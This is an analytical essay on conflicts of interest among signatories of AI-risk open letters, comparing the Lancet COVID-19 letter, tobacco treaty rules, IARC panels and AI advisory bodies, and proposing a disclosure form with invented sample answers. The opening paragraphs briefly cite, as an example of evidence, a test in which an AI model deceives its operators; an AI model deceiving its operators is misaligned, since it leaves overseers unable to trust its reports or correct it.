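Laboratory experiments mostly suggest that people trust advice too much when the adviser has a conflict of interest. Doctors who read about drug trials might do the opposite and distrust a good trial because a company paid for it.

Cochrane's findings justify giving industry-funded trials somewhat less weight. But a rigorous trial is strong evidence whoever pays for it, and a doctor who ignores one may withhold a drug that works. Similarly, if a researcher at an AI company publishes a test in which a model deceives its operators, and others can repeat the test, the researcher's shares in the company have little bearing on the result. Dismissing the result because of those shares would mean ignoring good evidence of danger.

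Expert readers might also ignore a disclosure because they don't know what to do with it, or because they feel able to judge a paper from its contents. The extinction statement is a single sentence with no methods to inspect, so nearly all of its persuasive force comes from its signatories' names. Disclosure would therefore probably affect opinions of the statement more than opinions of a scientific paper, for better or worse.

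Researchers who run disclosure experiments disagree about how far to trust them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure looks most helpful in experiments that make an adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Real advisers usually believe what they say, which makes any bias harder to spot. By contrast, Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, object that much earlier research confused having a conflict of interest with giving bad advice. Many practitioners say that advisers with conflicts more typically give honest advice.

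Both criticisms apply in the case of the company heads who signed. Few critics accused them of lying, so experiments in which disclosure exposes a liar are a poor guide. So are experiments in which the advice is bad by design, because nobody can yet check whether the warning was correct. People deciding whether to believe a warning about extinction also get no feedback. In the last three of the six coin rounds, the researchers announced the jar's value after everyone had guessed, although this didn't seem to help the estimators.

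In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin experiment in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. AI executives also compete, but their customers and investors choose a company for its products, so an executive whose forecast of the danger was wrong might not lose any sales.

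A more promising remedy is to show people a second opinion. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it beside unbiased advice. For the extinction statement, this would mean comparing what the executives signed with the views of people who have no stake. The AI Impacts surveys of researchers in universities and industry come fairly close to providing those views.

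None of these experiments shows how people respond when someone discloses an interest and then warns against their own product. Cain mentions a related finding from finance that managers who release bad news about their company's future earnings seem more credible, at least in the short term. Readers might likewise trust an AI executive's warning more after learning about the executive's shares, because the executive would seem to be risking their own money. Or they might see the warning as advertising and trust it less. To find out, researchers could give the extinction statement to randomly chosen groups of readers, attribute it to a professor or a chief executive, and tell only some of each group how many shares the signatory owned.

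## How other expert bodies and open letters handle interested signatories

In the disclosure experiments, the researchers knew every adviser's incentive because they had set it themselves, whereas journal editors usually know only what authors choose to tell them. In February 2020 the Lancet published an open letter about the origin of COVID-19 whose authors declared no competing interests, and the journal corrected the declaration 16 months later.

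### The Lancet letter on COVID-19

Twenty-seven scientists signed the letter, which the journal published on 18 February 2020. Most of it expressed solidarity with Chinese doctors and researchers. It also condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that Covid-19 does not have a natural origin".

One of the 27 was Peter Daszak, president of EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studies viruses that might spread from animals to people. The US National Institutes of Health gave EcoHealth a grant in 2014 to study bat coronaviruses, and the award listed the Wuhan Institute of Virology as a participant, according to the *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) from the US health department (HHS). Thacker reported in *Covid-19*, a 2021 BMJ news article, that EcoHealth passed on around $600,000 to the institute. If the virus had escaped from that laboratory, Daszak would have been a funder and colleague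 of the people responsible, so he had an obvious interest in the conclusion he signed, that the virus had a natural origin.

Daszak had also drafted the letter. The campaign group US Right to Know obtained emails, which it published in *No need for you to sign the statement Ralph*, in which Daszak discussed with two collaborators, Ralph Baric and Linfa Wang, whether all three should leave their names off. He wanted to publish the letter without linking it to their collaboration, "so we maximize an independent voice". Baric agreed not to sign, writing, "Otherwise it looks self-serving, and we lose impact." Daszak did sign, but the letter did not identify him as its organiser.

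If the interested signatories had withdrawn, it would have helped to hide a conflict of interest, although withdrawing is normally a remedy for one. Readers would have taken the letter for the spontaneous view of outsiders, when an insider had written it and chosen whom to ask to sign.

Richard Horton, the Lancet's editor, told a House of Commons committee in December 2021 that the journal asks all authors to declare their competing interests and trusts their answers, because it publishes hundreds of authors a week and can't investigate each one. The editors learned of Daszak's ties "very quickly", from public criticism of the letter. Daszak told them that his work on bat coronaviruses in China made him an expert and was not a competing interest. Horton said it took the journal "over a year to persuade him".

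Daszak was right that he was an expert, but his expertise and his conflict came from the same work. Many company signatories of the extinction statement are in the same position. The Lancet could also have acted without Daszak's agreement. Once the editors knew the declaration was wrong, a short note would have warned readers in spring 2020, when many were forming their opinions.

The Lancet published its addendum on 21 June 2021. In the passage quoted by The Blaze, it said that medical journals ask for disclosure of "financial and non-financial relationships" that may bear on a text, and that opinions may differ on what counts as a competing interest. It had invited all 27 authors to reconsider their declarations. Daszak submitted a long statement on EcoHealth's funding and its work in China, including its production of a few recombinant bat coronaviruses. Times Higher Education noted that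 the statement did not explicitly mention his work with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the relationship critics had complained about. "Too little too late," wrote Alina Chan, a molecular biologist who thought a laboratory origin should be investigated.

Two weeks later, 24 of the 27 published a second letter, *Science, not speculation, is essential to determine how SARS-CoV-2 reached humans* (Calisher, Carroll and colleagues, 2021). Its much fuller disclosures showed that other signatories had ties like Daszak's. James Hughes sat on EcoHealth's board. John Mackenzie had advised a centre at the Wuhan institute until 2011, and Jonna Mazet was collaborating with the institute and ran a US-funded project that had supported work there. Daszak's own paragraph still referred only to "a range of universities" and government organisations in China, while the word "Wuhan" appeared under Mackenzie's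 and Mazet's initials. The disclosures also mentioned that Mazet's husband owned a construction company. Such details can make important ties harder to find in a long disclosure.

After the correction, Daszak stepped aside that June from the Lancet task force he chaired on the origin of the virus. The July disclosures listed him and five other signatories of the letter as members, so the journal's commission had asked people to investigate a hypothesis they had publicly condemned. Jeffrey Sachs, the economist who chaired the commission, closed the task force in September because of its links to EcoHealth.

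That same month the Lancet printed *An appeal for an objective, open, and transparent scientific debate*, a reply in which van Helden, Butler and 14 other scientists objected that the original authors had associated any alternative view with conspiracy theories. Until then the journal had published only letters that supported a natural origin, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jury still out on lab-leak Covid-19 origins, researchers say in Lancet letter*. The addendum probably explains only part of this change. Horton attributed the more open debate to a March 2021 World Health Organization (WHO) report, which had listed a laboratory leak as one of four possible routes, though an extremely unlikely one.

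Disclosure came too late to affect how people first used the letter. The Washington Examiner's *Daszak and scientists stand by Lancet letter condemning Wuhan lab ‘conspiracy theories’* reports that news outlets had used the letter to shut down debate. Horton denied that it had silenced anyone, since the WHO went ahead with its investigation. That is a fair answer about the WHO, but it doesn't cover reporters and scientists who may have stopped asking about a lab origin because 27 apparently disinterested experts had called the idea a conspiracy theory. The coin-jar experiments suggest that a correct declaration might not have made readers sceptical enough, but reporters would at least have known what to ask.

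None of this shows that the letter was wrong about the virus. In the University of Sydney's *Covid conspiracies hamper our ability to prevent next pandemic* (2025), virologists who had studied the question early in 2020 still thought the wildlife trade was very likely the source, but they had taken a laboratory origin seriously and wrote that the idea "is not, in itself, a conspiracy theory". Bannan's *Assessing the Origin of the COVID19 Pandemic Is Still Important* (2026) describes how scientists and governments remain divided, and how the US Department of Energy and the CIA have moved towards the laboratory explanation. Daszak's conflict of interest reduced the weight his word deserved, and concealing it reduced the weight of the other signatures too, because nobody could still tell which were independent.

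In January 2025 the US government barred Daszak and EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, as the House Oversight Committee announced in *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025). The health department's memorandum attributes the penalty to EcoHealth's handling of the grant, not to the letter. It cites a progress report that arrived nearly two years late, an experiment that may have exceeded a limit on viral growth without EcoHealth reporting it, and laboratory notebooks from Wuhan that the NIH never received. EcoHealth disputed the finding about the experiment.

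Readers of the extinction statement were better informed than readers of the Lancet letter, because CAIS openly organised the statement and printed "CEO, OpenAI" under Altman's name. Signatories such as Jaan Tallinn, whose entry didn't mention his investment in Anthropic, are a closer parallel to the Lancet case. But CAIS never asked him about investments, whereas the Lancet asked its authors directly about their interests and printed a wrong answer.

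### Excluding an industry from government decisions

The strictest rule in wide use applies to tobacco. Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco health policies "from commercial and other vested interests" of the industry. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which the treaty's members agreed on in November 2008, start from the principle that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health.

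Under the guidelines, governments should deal with tobacco companies only when "strictly necessary" to regulate them, and in public where possible. They should keep industry employees off committees and advisory groups that set health policy. They should not accept a tobacco law that a company has helped to draft, or a voluntary code that the industry offers in place of an enforceable one. Officials should declare and sell any shares in tobacco companies.

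These are recommendations, which countries apply as far as their own laws permit. But Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Brief Summary of WHO FCTC Articles and Key Provisions of their Guidelines* (2026) explains that members have to take them into account when working out their obligations under the treaty.

Applied to AI, the same rules would have changed much of what has happened since 2022. OpenAI's staff could still have met European officials about the AI Act if the officials needed information from them, but the officials would have told the public about the meeting, which instead came to light through a freedom of information request. California's legislators could not have adopted wording that Anthropic proposed for SB 1047. Altman's testimony to the Senate would have been acceptable, because public hearings are a preferred form of contact under the guidelines.

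Under these guidelines, governments should not endorse the tobacco industry's participation in any tobacco control initiative, even a well-meaning one, because good works improve the industry's image. A government that organised its own statement on the dangers of smoking, for example, should not accept a cigarette company as a partner. This concern resembles the charge that AI executives signed the AI statement to look responsible. But the guidelines apply only to governments, so a private charity could still collect a tobacco executive's signature.

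The reasons for the tobacco rule don't transfer easily to AI. The guidelines describe a product that scientists have proved to be addictive and lethal, and they cite the World Health Assembly's resolution that the industry had worked for years "with the express intention of subverting" public health policy. The conclusion that the conflict is irreconcilable rests on that history and on the fact that selling more cigarettes can't serve public health. An AI company might serve the public by selling a safe, useful system. Anyone proposing an equivalent rule for AI would have to show that the companies' interests and the public's are as thoroughly opposed, or that the companies have behaved as badly.

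### Taking an expert's knowledge without their judgement

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, has a rule for experts in Daszak's position. Its working groups assess how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer. When the person who knows most about a chemical has worked for its manufacturer, IARC can admit that person as an "invited specialist".

IARC's *List of Participants* (2019) for one meeting bars invited specialists from chairing the meeting or a subgroup and from drafting text on "the description or interpretation of cancer data". In the working groups that classify substances, invited specialists also take no part in the final evaluation. They can still explain how people are exposed to a substance and answer questions about it.

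Companies can also send observers, who have even less say. Under IARC's rules, observers may not draft or revise anything, and may speak only if the chair invites them, usually after the experts have discussed the data.

Everyone who attends, including observers, must declare their interests before IARC confirms the invitation. Officials assess the declarations, publish significant conflicts beside the attendees' names, and check the declarations again when the meeting opens. Each list of attendees also gives an address where anyone can report a conflict that IARC has missed. The Lancet had no such procedure for its letter, and outsiders found the problem.

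The published entries are much more informative than an affiliation line. IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018) has a footnote on Daniele Wikoff, who worked for the consulting firm ToxStrategies. CAIS's format would have given only the firm's name. IARC also reported that the firm had done research for the American Beverage Association, and that the association had paid it to prepare comments and had paid for Wikoff's travel to the meeting as an observer. Readers unfamiliar with ToxStrategies could therefore see which industry had an interest in Wikoff's attendance.

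IARC's form also covers non-financial interests. IARC's *Preliminary Short List of Participants* (2024) gives "public statements and positions related to the subject of the meeting" as an example. By that standard, someone who had signed the extinction statement, or had publicly ridiculed the idea that AI could cause human extinction, would have to declare this before joining a panel on that question, but would not automatically lose their place.

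### The medical journals' form

Medical journals apply a looser rule because they deal with far more people. Many use a standard form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose guidance the Lancet cited in its addendum. Authors use it to report support for the manuscript itself, with no time limit, and other relevant relationships from the previous 36 months, including grants, consulting fees, payment for lectures or expert testimony, patents, board seats, and shares or share options. Relevant relationships include those with any company or nonprofit whose interests the manuscript might affect. The committee advises authors who are unsure about a relationship to list it.

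Tallinn would have had to report his Anthropic shares on such a form, and Scott Aaronson his work for OpenAI. Some of the other professors on CAIS's list would probably have had to report research gifts and consulting contracts. The form doesn't require exact sums, so readers may not be able to tell a founder's fortune from an intern's few shares.

An author with a conflict can publish anyway. The journal prints the author's answers and lets readers judge them, but as Horton admitted, it has no routine way to check whether they are true. Detailed questions still have an advantage over a general one, because an author who believes that work in Wuhan isn't a "competing interest", as Daszak apparently did, would find it harder to leave out a grant when a form asks for grants.

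### Official scientific panels on AI

Governments have set independence rules of varying strictness for their AI advisory panels. The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel whose members must show that they are independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, and must publish a declaration of interests. A Google DeepMind employee could not meet the independence requirement, and it seems that a professor who ran a small AI start-up could not either. An outside investor such as Tallinn would also have trouble claiming independence.

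If members of this panel suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, they can send a formal alert to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for such models. The alert may lead to an investigation, so a member with shares in one company could profit from an alert about its rival.

The United Nations set milder rules for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. The 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, so one company could have up to two employees on the panel. The panel summarises research for governments and cannot prescribe policy or investigate anyone.

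The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, also summarises research without recommending particular policies. Its first edition, to which 96 experts contributed, was published in January 2025. Independent writers had full discretion over the text. A panel nominated by governments and international bodies advised them, and the outside reviewers included AI companies. As at IARC, the companies could point out errors and supply facts but did not decide what the report would say.

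Bengio has interests of his own under IARC's broad definition, because he signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement before he took on the report. A large group of contributors with differing views offers some protection against a chair's opinions, regardless of the rules on financial interests.

### Who could sign later AI letters

Organisers of later open letters about AI have tried different rules for who may sign and different ways to check identities, but they have made less progress on financial interests.

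The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on things that AI must never do or be used for. A month later the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI* defends the finding that AI can worsen discrimination, and the Leiden Declaration concerns the use of AI in mathematics.

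| Statement | Who could sign | Printed beside the name | Financial interests on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-lines call | People in any line of work, including AI company staff | Job title and employer, sometimes past ones | None |
| Superintelligence statement | Anyone | Job title or a short description | None |
| AI bias letter | People with an academic affiliation or a PhD | Usually a post and an institution | None |
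| Leiden Declaration | Mathematicians, students and people in business | An identity mark for most, with a post, an institution or a comment | None |

Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists about 225 initial signatories, of whom 39 (about 17%) then worked for four large developers: 26 at Google or Google DeepMind, eight at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and one at Microsoft. Company signatories made up a similar share of the extinction statement's list the day after its launch, at 18%. But none of the 39 ran one of these companies. Most were researchers and engineers, who had less to gain from favourable publicity than company heads and more reason to worry about annoying an employer.

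Some entries on this list are more informative than those on CAIS's. Several people gave more than one affiliation, and a few listed a former job at Google, a tie that would not show in a current job title. Tallinn appeared as a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an affiliation more relevant to AI than the one in his 2023 entry, but the listing still didn't include his stake in Anthropic.

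Of the four, only the bias letter has a formal entry requirement, and that requirement is a poor filter for conflicts of interest. According to a footnote, every signatory either has an academic affiliation or "has received a Ph.D." Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis could have signed because both have doctorates, but Altman, who left university without a degree, could not. Selecting people by training makes sense for a letter that asserts a scientific consensus, but the rule doesn't check who pays them. One signatory, Solon Barocas, lists Microsoft Research alongside Cornell, and another works at a research centre of the defence company RTX.

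The letter also states that affiliations are "for identification purposes only". Organisers add this line so that nobody mistakes a professor's signature for the university's. The precaution is sensible, but it treats the affiliation as a way to identify the signatory, while a reader worried about conflicts needs it as evidence of who might have influenced that person.

The Leiden Declaration's organisers put the most effort into showing that signatories are who they claim to be. The declaration's *Signatories* lists 4,443 names, many with a mark for a verified email address or for ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent number. Of 100 entries on one page of the list, 74 had the ORCID mark, 11 had a verified email and 15 had neither. An ORCID number can help readers check a researcher's interests, because it often leads to their publications and the funding they acknowledge,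 but few readers will look these up.

Even with verification, readers can't always identify a signatory. One entry with a verified email gives only the name "David" and the University of Amsterdam. The organisers presumably know that he controls the address.

The optional comments are the most revealing part of that page. Jose Enrique Rangel Ramirez wrote that he was signing on behalf of his cybersecurity firm, which also works on AI governance, and he praised the international standard for managing AI that the firm promotes. Few signatories would volunteer so much, and he apparently meant to explain his support rather than disclose a conflict. Another signatory asked how we can live "if we lose the fountain of human intelligence". Professional mathematicians have a stake in how much of their work AI takes over, even if no company pays them.

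None of these four lists would have alerted a reader to a case like Daszak's, because his name, job and email address were all genuine. The employees' letter of June 2024 let some signatories withhold even their names.

### Whether strictness follows power

The rules are generally stricter where a body's decisions have more direct consequences. Governments keep tobacco companies out of writing laws that bind everyone. The EU excludes people tied to AI providers from a panel that can prompt an investigation, while the UN requires only disclosure from members of a panel whose role is limited to informing. Organisers of open letters, which have no decision-making power, ask signatories for a job title.

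American drug committees don't fit this pattern. Their votes help determine whether a medicine reaches patients, which is arguably more power than IARC has when it classifies a chemical, yet members with financial conflicts of interest have voted for years. Regulators have allowed this partly because independent specialists in a particular disease can be hard to find. Tobacco is an exception in the other direction. Governments take advice from the car and food industries on equally binding laws, so the power to legislate can't alone explain why they exclude cigarette makers. The tobacco industry's record of deception explains more, as does governments' ability to learn about the harm of smoking from doctors.

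AI seems closer to the drug committees than to tobacco on this last point, since much of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies. That is a reason to use something like IARC's invited specialists, at least on official panels, unless outside evaluators gain enough access that company experts are less needed.

The number of people involved also affects how closely their interests can be checked. IARC invites a few dozen people to a meeting and can read every declaration carefully, which would be impractical for the Leiden Declaration's 4,443 signatories. But its organisers could have added a question about financial interests to the form with little effort, and CAIS could have checked the answers to a similar question from the fifty or so people whose names it displayed most prominently.

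Formal power is also an unreliable guide to influence. The Lancet letter could not close or fund an investigation, so by the usual pattern it needed only a loose conflict-of-interest rule. Reporters still treated the letter as close to a verdict. In December 2025, almost six years after the letter was published, a US Senate inquiry into American funding of a Wuhan laboratory asked the Lancet for all its records on coronaviruses from 2018 to 2022, Rigby and Satija reported.

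## Whether affiliation should bar signing, and what to disclose

Nobody appears to have proposed a formal bar on company signatories, in May 2023 or since. Critics of the statement argued that company names deserved less weight, or that the executives had bad motives. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, and Sullivan reported that critics doubted the signatories' good faith. A reader can share both doubts and still want Altman's name on the list as a record of what he was willing to sign.

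Critics of a later letter didn't ask to bar industry employees from signing either, although all 1,134 signatories worked for AI companies, nearly all of them at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, in case the world needs them. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists three objections: that China would not wait, that the companies "could just stop" by themselves, and that large firms were again trying to shut out small ones. O'Callahan (2026), one of the Google engineers who signed, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he believed everyone he knew on the list was sincere. That fairly answers an accusation about motives, but sincere people can still have conflicts of interest.

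The closest thing to a rule against industry-affiliated signatories comes from academics who oppose the uncritical use of AI in universities. In *Open Letter*, Guest wrote that scholarly discussion "must be free from the conflicts of interest caused by industry funding". Applied strictly to open letters, this standard would exclude many professors as well as company staff, but Guest was writing about teaching and research.

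Organisers have mostly welcomed signatories from AI companies. The Future of Life Institute listed AI company executives, including Emad Mostaque, among the notable signatories of its 2025 statement on superintelligence. In future, organisers could instead exclude everyone from AI companies or only the people with the most at stake, list company signatories separately, or keep a single list and publish every signatory's interests.

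### Excluding everyone from AI companies

Barring all industry-affiliated signatories would have removed the easiest reason to dismiss the extinction statement while losing little expert support. The original list would still have had 308 signatories, and critics would have had to argue about the danger instead of Altman's motives. Executives could still have testified, published essays and given interviews. A bar also doesn't rely on readers to discount a signature by the right amount when the signatory has a conflict of interest, which people in disclosure experiments generally failed to do.

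The main objection to a bar is that it would exclude the people who know most about unreleased models. How much this matters depends on what the statement says. Someone who signs a sentence about extinction shares no technical detail, so readers learn only that an insider agrees. They would learn more from a published test result, which a bar on signing wouldn't prevent.

Sometimes, though, a letter is informative because insiders signed it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that it was "striking" to see so many staff from rival companies agree on the pacing letter. If 1,134 professors had made the same request, the public would have learned nothing about opinion inside the companies. According to a copy of the public list from launch day, Swante Scholz of Google wrote beside his signature, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race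 dynamics", which a professor could not have written.

Employees already have reasons to keep quiet, such as the exit terms that put Kokotajlo's OpenAI shares at risk. The employees who wrote the June 2024 letter about AI dangers argued that, without effective government oversight of AI companies, they were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public" (quoted in The Hill). An organiser who excluded them for owning shares would turn away people who had spoken up despite a financial reason to stay silent.

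Employees should also be free not to sign. Anthropic endorsed the pacing letter and its chief executive signed it. By that evening about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, according to a rough count reprinted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, which may explain the whole difference, but some employees may have signed because their chief executive had. A bar would remove that pressure, but it would also exclude every employee who wanted to sign.

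A signature can also be quoted later against the signatory. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies, records Altman's signature on the extinction statement near his later testimony that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Barring him from signing would have made little difference, because the same page cites his 2015 essay and his 2023 request for licensing. But for an executive who rarely talks about extinction, the signature may be the only statement available to quote.

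Barring all signatories with industry ties suits a statement meant purely as independent expert testimony. But CAIS also wanted to show who was worried, and leaving out people from AI companies would have given a false picture of that.

### Excluding executives and large shareholders

A narrower bar would exclude people with the most severe conflicts but still let engineers sign. Only five chief executives of AI developers signed in May 2023, so nearly the whole list would have remained even if CAIS had excluded them along with founders and major investors. Chief executives also least need an open letter to be heard.

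The three company heads who signed the statement may gain the most from the other names on it. The Center for AI Safety's press release listed them alongside textbook authors and Turing Award winners. A hurried reader could easily take everyone listed for a disinterested expert, and a company head in that group looks more like a worried scientist than someone selling a product.

The scientists also gained publicity from the executives' signatures. Roose's report in the New York Times had "Industry Leaders" in its headline and opened with them. Hinton had been warning about AI in public for weeks, so another letter from professors alone would probably have received less attention. Organisers who exclude executives would probably reach a smaller audience.

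A bar would be hard to apply in practice because job titles are a poor guide to whom to exclude, even when nobody is trying to evade the rule. Dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI signed the pacing letter as "Member of Technical Staff", including Mike Krieger, previously Anthropic's chief product officer. Wojciech Zaremba signed the extinction statement as a co-founder of OpenAI and the pacing letter as "Head of AI Resilience, OpenAI Foundation", a post at a nonprofit. Anyone who wanted to evade the rule could also ask for a vaguer title.

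A limit on shareholdings would bar an investor such as Tallinn, but only if the organiser asked what he owned. It would also have odd results if used alone. A $1 million limit would have allowed Altman to sign in 2023, when he held no OpenAI shares directly, but would bar an engineer who owns 0.001% of Anthropic today.

Executives barred from signing could still endorse the text from outside. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes statements from OpenAI and Anthropic supporting the pacing letter. An executive who endorsed a text this way would get much of the credit for signing while choosing their own wording. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues for this reason that they should sign. Company heads have said in passing that they would like more time, and the essay urges employees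 to press them to sign a definite text, making it harder for them to dismiss coordination as impossible.

This argument seems stronger than the worry about prestige. An organiser can limit borrowed prestige by reordering the names and changing the press release, but can get an executive's agreement to fixed wording only by letting the executive sign.

### Printing two lists

Organisers can list groups of signatories separately without turning anyone away. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (June 2024), a letter from AI company employees, lists Bengio, Hinton and Russell under a separate heading as endorsers. Readers can see that the employees are describing their own workplaces and that the scientists support them.

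For the extinction statement, CAIS could have listed the 68 signatories from companies separately from the 308 others. Altman would not have appeared two places below Bengio, and reporters would have had an exact count of industry signatories when critics called the statement an industry project. CAIS would have lost only the impression of a single group, and it could have printed both lists on one page to show that the two groups agreed.

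But someone would have to sort the signatories into those with industry ties and those without, and two categories are too few. Aaronson was a professor on leave at OpenAI. Hinton had left Google the month the statement was published, and Bengio had co-founded an AI company years before. A professor with one small consulting contract would look like an industry employee if placed on the first list and like someone with no ties if placed on the second.

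An organiser who heads the second list "independent" is guaranteeing something nobody has checked. On the 2023 list, that heading would have covered Tallinn and Moskovitz, and given readers more reason to trust their signatures than no heading at all. "Not employed by an AI company" would be accurate, but it would still group investors with signatories who have no financial stake.

### Keeping one list and publishing interests

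If organisers publish one list with a disclosure beside each name, they don't have to divide signatories into two groups. Readers can see that a founder and an intern have different interests, and anyone who wants an independent list can make one by removing the signatories whose ties they think matter.

Most readers won't go to that trouble, and the experiments on disclosure give little reason to think that those who do will make the right allowance. The form's questions about share options and relatives may also put nervous researchers off signing, which the one-sentence text was meant to avoid. Those most likely to be put off might be junior employees, who have mild conflicts and don't want colleagues to know what they own.

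Publishing signatories' interests is still the best default, because a bar or a pair of lists would need the same information to work properly. The organiser could also state at the top of the page how many signatories declared no tie to an AI company, and name only those people in a press release that appeals to scientific authority. This would keep the executives' names on the statement but reduce the prestige they gain from appearing alongside other signatories. It would also help readers who never look at individual entries.

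### A short disclosure form

On the form, "AI company" means any company that trains or sells AI models, or that supplies the chips or computing power for them, along with its parent and subsidiaries. "AI group" means a nonprofit or grant-maker that works mainly on AI, including one that campaigns about the dangers of AI.

1. Which AI companies or AI groups have employed you in the past three years?
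2. Do you own shares or options in an AI company worth more than $5,000, or any at all if the company is private? Give the company and a range: up to $1 million, $1 million to $100 million, or more.
3. Which AI companies or AI groups have given you grants, gifts, computing credits or consulting fees worth more than $5,000 in the past three years?
4. Do you sit on the board of an AI company or AI group, or formally advise one, paid or unpaid?
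5. Does your partner, parent, child or sibling have a tie that you would have to report above? Name the organisation and the kind of tie, but not the person.
6. Are you signing for yourself or for your employer?

Signatories may decline any question, and the organiser prints "declined to answer". A blank would be easy to overlook or to mistake for "none".

The people and companies in these completed forms are invented.

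| Question | Chief executive | Company researcher | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Company A, co-founder and chief executive | Company A; Company B until last year | None |
| Shares or options | Company A, over $100 million | Company A, up to $1 million | Company A, $1 million to $100 million |
| Grants and fees | None | None | Research gift from Company B |
| Boards and advice | Boards of Company A and a chip designer | None | Unpaid adviser to an AI safety charity |
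| Family | Brother employed by a cloud computing company | Declined to answer | None |
| Signing for | Company A | Self | Self |

The CAIS page would list the professor as "Professor of Computer Science" and give her university. But she invested in Company A when it was small and now owns more of it than the researcher does. A bar on company employees would exclude him and admit her. Two lists based on employment would put her with those without a company job, and many readers would trust her more than him for that reason.

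Her answers don't show which way her interests push her. A warning about AI might raise or lower the value of her shares, and her gift came from Company A's competitor. Readers have to judge the direction from the content of the letter. The form lets them ask this question, which they wouldn't think to ask if they saw only the usual affiliation line.

The most useful thing for a chief executive to disclose is whether they signed personally or for the company. Silicon Canals pointed out that personal signatures do not bind an employer, in reference to a July 2026 letter on AI and the economy signed by staff of several AI companies. Only a signature on the company's behalf gives critics something to quote if the company later lobbies against a related law, so readers should know which kind it is before they give the company credit.

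Letting signatories add a comment would also help, because a list of names alone can hide how their views differ. The Decoder pointed out that signatories of the pacing letter disagreed with one another in their comments. Dawn Song of Meta called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be needed, while Leo Gao of OpenAI thought that coordinating to slow down was necessary for survival.

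### Thresholds, checks and privacy

The $5,000 threshold comes from US rules for medical researchers with federal health funding, who must also report any stake in a private company. Those rules exempt pension and mutual funds that the researcher doesn't control, and a form for AI letters should do the same. Otherwise nearly everyone with a pension would have to declare shares in Microsoft or Nvidia, which would make the important answers hard to find.

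Shares worth $50,000 could matter a great deal to a doctoral student and hardly at all to a venture capitalist. Adjusting for this would mean asking signatories about their total wealth, which is too intrusive for an open letter. Reporting holdings in wide ranges is less precise than giving exact sums, but it distinguishes a founder from an employee and doesn't go out of date whenever the share price moves. Signatories can value private shares at the price investors paid in the latest funding round.

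Organisers can check employment fairly easily. The Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* lets mathematicians sign through ORCID, the researchers' registry, and fills in their affiliation from their public ORCID record. They can also sign through an emailed link. Neither method would reveal shares or consulting work, and no public register shows who holds options in a private American company.

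The organiser therefore has to rely mostly on honest answers, supported by spot checks and an address for reporting mistakes. Suppose that 38 of 376 signatories, about 10%, had left out a tie that a careful search would find. An organiser who checked 40 signatories chosen at random would have a 99% chance of catching at least one omission, and would probably catch about four. That is enough to show whether omissions are common without investigating hundreds of people. When the organiser finds an omission, the page should show the correction and its date within days, rather than the 16 months The Lancet took.

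Disclosure is harder for people who can't safely give their names. The pacing letter had 267 anonymous signatories at launch, nearly a quarter of the total. One is listed only as an employee of humans&, a start-up small enough that colleagues could probably identify the person from a job title and a shareholding. The organisers could confirm anonymous signatories' identities privately and publish only totals, such as how many own shares in their employer. Pseudonymous signatories need similar treatment. Mowshowitz quotes a post by an OpenAI employee known online as Roon, who wrote that the organisers had printed the pseudonym although Roon had supplied a real name with the signature. The organisers could have printed Roon's interests beside either name.

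Each entry should have a date, with later changes added below the original answers. The Center for AI Safety's page for the extinction statement lists Song as a Berkeley professor, but by July 2026 she was signing as a vice president at Meta. Jacob Coxon's entry on the pacing letter gives his employer as Anthropic, but six weeks later he announced that he was leaving, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Readers need the original entry to see what might have influenced a signature, and the latest one to see the person's current interests. Organisers could email signatories once a year to ask for changes, and show the date of each person's last reply.

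### Critics' letters and organisers

Letters that play down the danger need the same disclosure form. In July 2023 more than 1,370 people signed a letter rejecting the idea that "evil robot overlords" would destroy humanity, and Taylor (2023) reported that they included business founders and chief executives as well as academics. A founder who expects to pay for safety tests has an interest in reassuring the public. Yampolskiy thought any ethics panel would flag a conflict of interest when people who develop AI judge its dangers. If affiliation barred people only from signing warnings, the public would see industry signatures only on reassuring letters.

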